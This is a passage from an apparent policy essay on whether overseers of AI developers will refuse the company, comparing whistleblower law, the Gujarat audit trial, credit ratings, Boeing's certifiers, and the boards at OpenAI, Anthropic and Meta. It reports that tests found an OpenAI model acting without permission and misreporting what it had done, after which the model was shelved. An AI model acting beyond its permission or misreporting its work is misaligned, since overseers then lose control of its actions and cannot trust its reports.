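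A duty to publish test scores, the number of test runs and a list of incidents should therefore be fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge, since the answer depends on judgment and experts disagree. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by letting developers choose their own methods and wording, but that freedom makes their reports harder to compare.

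The Constitution also limits bans on false statements. States may punish fraud and misleading advertising, but a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. California could probably enforce SB 53 against a company that misdescribes a model it sells. Enforcing it against an executive's essay about how governments should regulate AI would be harder to defend, because the essay is much closer to political speech.

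### Employees as a check

A company's staff can often tell whether its public statements are true, because they know what the tests found. OpenAI once gave departing employees a financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked them to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

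Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but the company changed its policy only after a journalist obtained the documents.

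In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They said the agreements required staff to tell the company before speaking to regulators and to give up payments the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

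Bommasani and colleagues had recommended to California's governor that employees get more legal protection, and SB 53 now bars developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a danger. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, these staff may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

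The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a salesperson who overheard that a model had failed a test might not qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors at least once a quarter. Federal law also protects people who report securities fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained more of this protection when the company listed its shares.

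None of these channels includes a journalist or an independent safety group, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the groups that had examined the Hugging Face attack.

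OpenAI said it had fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both statements could be true if the rules covered more than confidential information, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the messages. A developer needs to protect information that could help someone steal a model. But employees may find it hard to know which safety concerns they can discuss with an outside expert, and the dismissals could deter others from consulting one.

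On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared and why it justified firing them, and set a deadline of 13 November. They could not compel him to answer, because the minority party cannot issue subpoenas. *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained this limit when discussing an earlier set of letters. Democrats will gain the subpoena power in January, when they take control of the House.

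In their letter, the lawmakers also cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this warning when it answered the lawmakers' first letter in August.

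If this account is accurate, the two employees had warned the people with the authority to slow the tests. Whistleblower law could have protected the employees from being fired for it, but it would not have required the executives to act on the warning.

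## Do overseers chosen or paid by the company say no?

The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring could not stop the tests. Someone with the power to refuse might have stopped them, but overseers may hesitate to refuse a company that chose or pays them. Economists have tested this directly with pollution auditors in India. The evidence from finance and aviation is less clear, and there are only a few cases from AI companies so far.

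### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Under the usual system, the factory hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample its waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could be barred from auditing.

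Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories. They chose about half at random and made several changes there together:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, which was enough to cover the measurements. Other factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
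- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked factories under the usual system, where auditors did not expect checks. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of readings at these factories as within the legal limit, with 73% of all readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found that 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

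Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that incentives mattered, not just the honesty or skill of particular auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

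Only the dirtiest factories seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board rarely threatened to close a factory slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed factories' behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on the results. An honest audit of an AI model may have little effect if nobody can penalise the developer for a bad result.

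The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all the changes and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also thought the changes depended on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some rechecking. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. There is weaker evidence on two of the changes: reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at factories under the usual system.

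The FRONTIER Act's plan for AI verifiers resembles Gujarat's old rules, under which the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest. American officials might enforce such a threat more firmly, and they would have far fewer verifiers to watch, but it would be unwise to rely on the threat alone. A public institute could rerun a random fifth of each verifier's tests on the same version of the model, although a judgment about whether safeguards are good enough is harder to recheck than a pollution reading from a chimney.

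Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, says academic auditors now recheck the audits. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might shrink if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors. They also suggested assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company.

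### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses the gap between the two changes to compare the grades the agencies gave the same bonds.

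When investors paid S&P, its bond grades were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its grades rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees or that had weaker credit, where an issuer had more to gain from a generous grade.

The rise doesn't prove that S&P's new grades were wrong, because its earlier ones might have been too harsh. But an agency correcting a general error would probably have raised its grades for less lucrative clients too. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

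A study of a single rating agency found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side, although the agency employed both. This supports rules like those that separated bank analysts from bankers.

### Company audits after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Under the act, the partners in charge of an audit must also hand it over after five years, and independent directors, not managers, must hire the auditor.

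However, the company still pays the firm and can keep it indefinitely. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change firms from time to time, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on auditors selling many other services to the companies they audit may not have helped much. Auditors are supposed to warn investors when a company may not survive the next year. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to give that warning about struggling clients. Marshall Geiger and two colleagues found in 2005 that auditors had become more likely to give it before a bankruptcy. But they dated the change from December 2001, before the act was passed, so the shock of Enron's collapse may explain more of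 it than the ban does.

The evidence for inspections is better. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but some foreign governments would not let its inspectors in. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those it could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

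Even so, inspectors find a lot of poor work. In about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, and inspectors often pick riskier audits. Inspections also work less well if auditors know which audits will be inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid $50 million in 2019 to settle a case in which its staff had obtained secret lists of audits due for inspection and had revised old paperwork.

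### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, supervised by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people. The FAA used to appoint them itself, but under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, Boeing's managers selected them.

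In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing certifiers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing was then seeking approval for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software contributed to the plane's fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of the certifiers had asked what would happen if a sensor failed or the software activated repeatedly, as later happened in the crashes. His colleagues did not investigate the questions thoroughly, and he did not raise them with the FAA. The staff concluded that the certification system had an inherent conflict of interest. But they also found that FAA managers, who are public employees, had sometimes given way too, overruling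 their own experts in Boeing's favour.

Congress changed the system that December. The FAA must now approve each certifier, certifiers can talk directly to FAA engineers, and managers who interfere with certifiers' work can face penalties. But Boeing still pays the certifiers. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs.

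American aviation has used delegation for decades and has become extremely safe, and the engineers who designed a system understand it better than a visiting official does. These are good reasons to use a manufacturer's staff for routine approvals, but the certifier's silence shows the danger of relying on them for a new and poorly understood feature. The same problem could arise with evaluators embedded in Anthropic or OpenAI if the company picked them and set their pay.

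### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Three of the four were outsiders with no shares in the company, and the fourth was its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

Toner, one of the outsiders, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a specific case. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve releases, and in late 2022 Altman told the directors that it had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. An employee also told the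 directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

The directors depended on a few executives for much of their evidence. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. It relied heavily on material from Murati, and he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. A board with its own investigators could have tested those claims before acting on them.

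The directors gave the public almost no details about the dismissal. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed interim chief executive, wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The crisis also put at risk a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which many employees expected to sell shares soon. Altman was back within five days, and Stokel-Walker notes that most of the directors who had removed him left.

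The outside directors could legally fire Altman and had no shares to lose, but the company could not operate without its staff and investors, who did have money at stake. The directors gave them little reason to accept a financial loss. A public account of the safety approvals might not have changed the outcome, since many employees were loyal to Altman for other reasons, but it would have made the decision harder to dismiss as a personal feud.

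The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary saying that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. The lawyers found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. They also found that the directors had acted too quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

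The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so their findings deserve some weight. But OpenAI did not publish a full report, and the directors who commissioned the review had joined under the deal that brought Altman back. The distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than the summary implies. If directors can't trust what an executive tells them about safety approvals, they can't oversee safety, even if they have no objection to a particular model.

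The episode may also have made later overseers more cautious. Caputo wrote in October 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left since the board was replaced. Some probably left for other reasons, but the researchers who stayed had seen the directors lose the dispute.

### The committee and the trust since then

There is no public example of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stopping a model that executives wanted to launch. The SSC is known to have requested two delays, but outsiders can't tell whether management resisted them.

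The public accounts don't credit the committee with the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though this looks like its most obvious opportunity to say no. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called shelving the model a "seemingly unilateral decision" by OpenAI. He gave the company credit for it but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide.

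Under the company's framework, Altman or his delegate would have made that decision. The SSC may have advised on it or agreed with it, but nobody has said so publicly. The episode shows that OpenAI's managers can hold back a product after a bad test, but not what the SSC would do if the managers wanted to release it.

A veto can also work without being used, because executives may withdraw a model they expect the SSC to block. So the small number of known refusals is weak evidence that the committee is passive. OpenAI could help outsiders judge this by publishing how many models the committee reviewed, how often it asked for changes, and whether management had already decided to make those changes.

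The known acts of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are all appointments. It put the software executive Jay Kreps on the company's board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust became a majority when it later chose Vas Narasimhan. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist, joined the trust itself in October 2026. Anthropic says the trustees choose new members "in consultation with" the company, so managers are consulted but don't make the final decision.

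There seems to be no public record of the trust removing a director or delaying a model. Amodei announced the pause in November 2026, and it is unclear whether the trustees had asked for it. A better test of the trust came in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. Earlier versions of its safety policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. If the trustees objected, neither they nor the company has said so publicly. They may have agreed with the change, since Anthropic's argument about competitors was serious.

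### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds, has overruled it many times. The board published its first decisions in January 2021 and hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's ruling on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

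Meta chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board and then selected the other early members with them. It put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company cannot take the money back, although the board will eventually need more. Members serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew twice. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

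In 2021 the board decided 20 cases and overturned Meta's decision in 14. Users had submitted more than a million appeals and the board chose which cases to hear, so this rate doesn't show how often Meta was wrong. In its best-known case, the board upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the Capitol riot but ruled that the company could not leave it open-ended. Meta then set a term of two years.

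The board has had less success when it needed Meta's cooperation. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed how widely a programme called cross-check shielded celebrities and politicians from normal enforcement. The board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but declined to suspend him.

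Meta's Oversight Board has even less influence over larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure. A board with the same powers over AI could tell a company to withdraw a harmful answer, but not to delay the release of the model that produced it.

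### Which conditions go with refusals

Comparing the cases suggests which arrangements make it easier for overseers to say no, but there are too few cases to isolate the effect of each arrangement. Most of the cases are also well known because something went wrong.

| Overseer | Who chose and paid them | How they got the facts | Protection from removal | Who heard their reasons | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
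| Gujarat auditors, old system | The factory | Their own measurements, if they took any | Little; the factory could hire someone else | The regulator | Falsely passed about 29% of readings |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | A random draw; a central fund | Their own measurements, partly rechecked | The factory could not replace them | The regulator | Falsely passed about 80% fewer |
| Boeing's certifiers before 2020 | Boeing | Direct access as employees | Weak | Mostly colleagues | At least one serious concern did not reach the FAA |
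| OpenAI's outside directors, 2023 | The board chose them; they held no shares | Mostly executives | Legal control, but no support from staff | The public got almost no detail | Dismissed Altman, who returned within five days |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, with the co-chairs; a trust that Meta funds | Largely Meta | Strong | The public | Overturned 14 of 20 decisions in 2021 |

Being chosen or paid by the company seems to matter most when the overseer needs more work from it. The monitoring board in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial did say no, but the members of such boards are mostly doctors and academics with other jobs. A verifier with only a handful of AI developers as clients would have much more to lose by saying no to one, which is a strong reason to assign verifiers to developers or to have AI Frontiers' insurers hire them.

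Overseers need access to information before they can say no, but access alone doesn't make them say it. Boeing's certifier had all the information he needed to object and did not. OpenAI's directors had to ask for paperwork before they could check what Altman had told them, and Meta's Oversight Board learned important facts about cross-check from a newspaper.

Overseers need protection for more than their formal positions. A Boeing certifier could keep his position and still fare badly in layoffs. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to stay but left anyway. Long terms would not have kept them in office unless the company could also have survived the threatened walkout.

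Publicity also helps overseers, because a company that ignores them has to explain itself. Meta's board publishes its reasons in every full decision, so outsiders can see when the company rejects its advice. But Gujarat's auditors became more honest without publishing anything, because their reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. An AI overseer could likewise keep dangerous details secret if an outside authority received its findings and could act on them.

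Overseers can also refuse more easily when refusing costs the company little. Removing a single post rarely affects Meta's revenue, so the Oversight Board's record is weak evidence of what it would do with a product worth billions. The torcetrapib board did oppose a product of that size, but it had more outside support than an AI company's overseers have. The SSC would face a comparable test if it objected to a major model shortly before OpenAI's postponed share sale, when employees and investors would again have a lot of money at stake.
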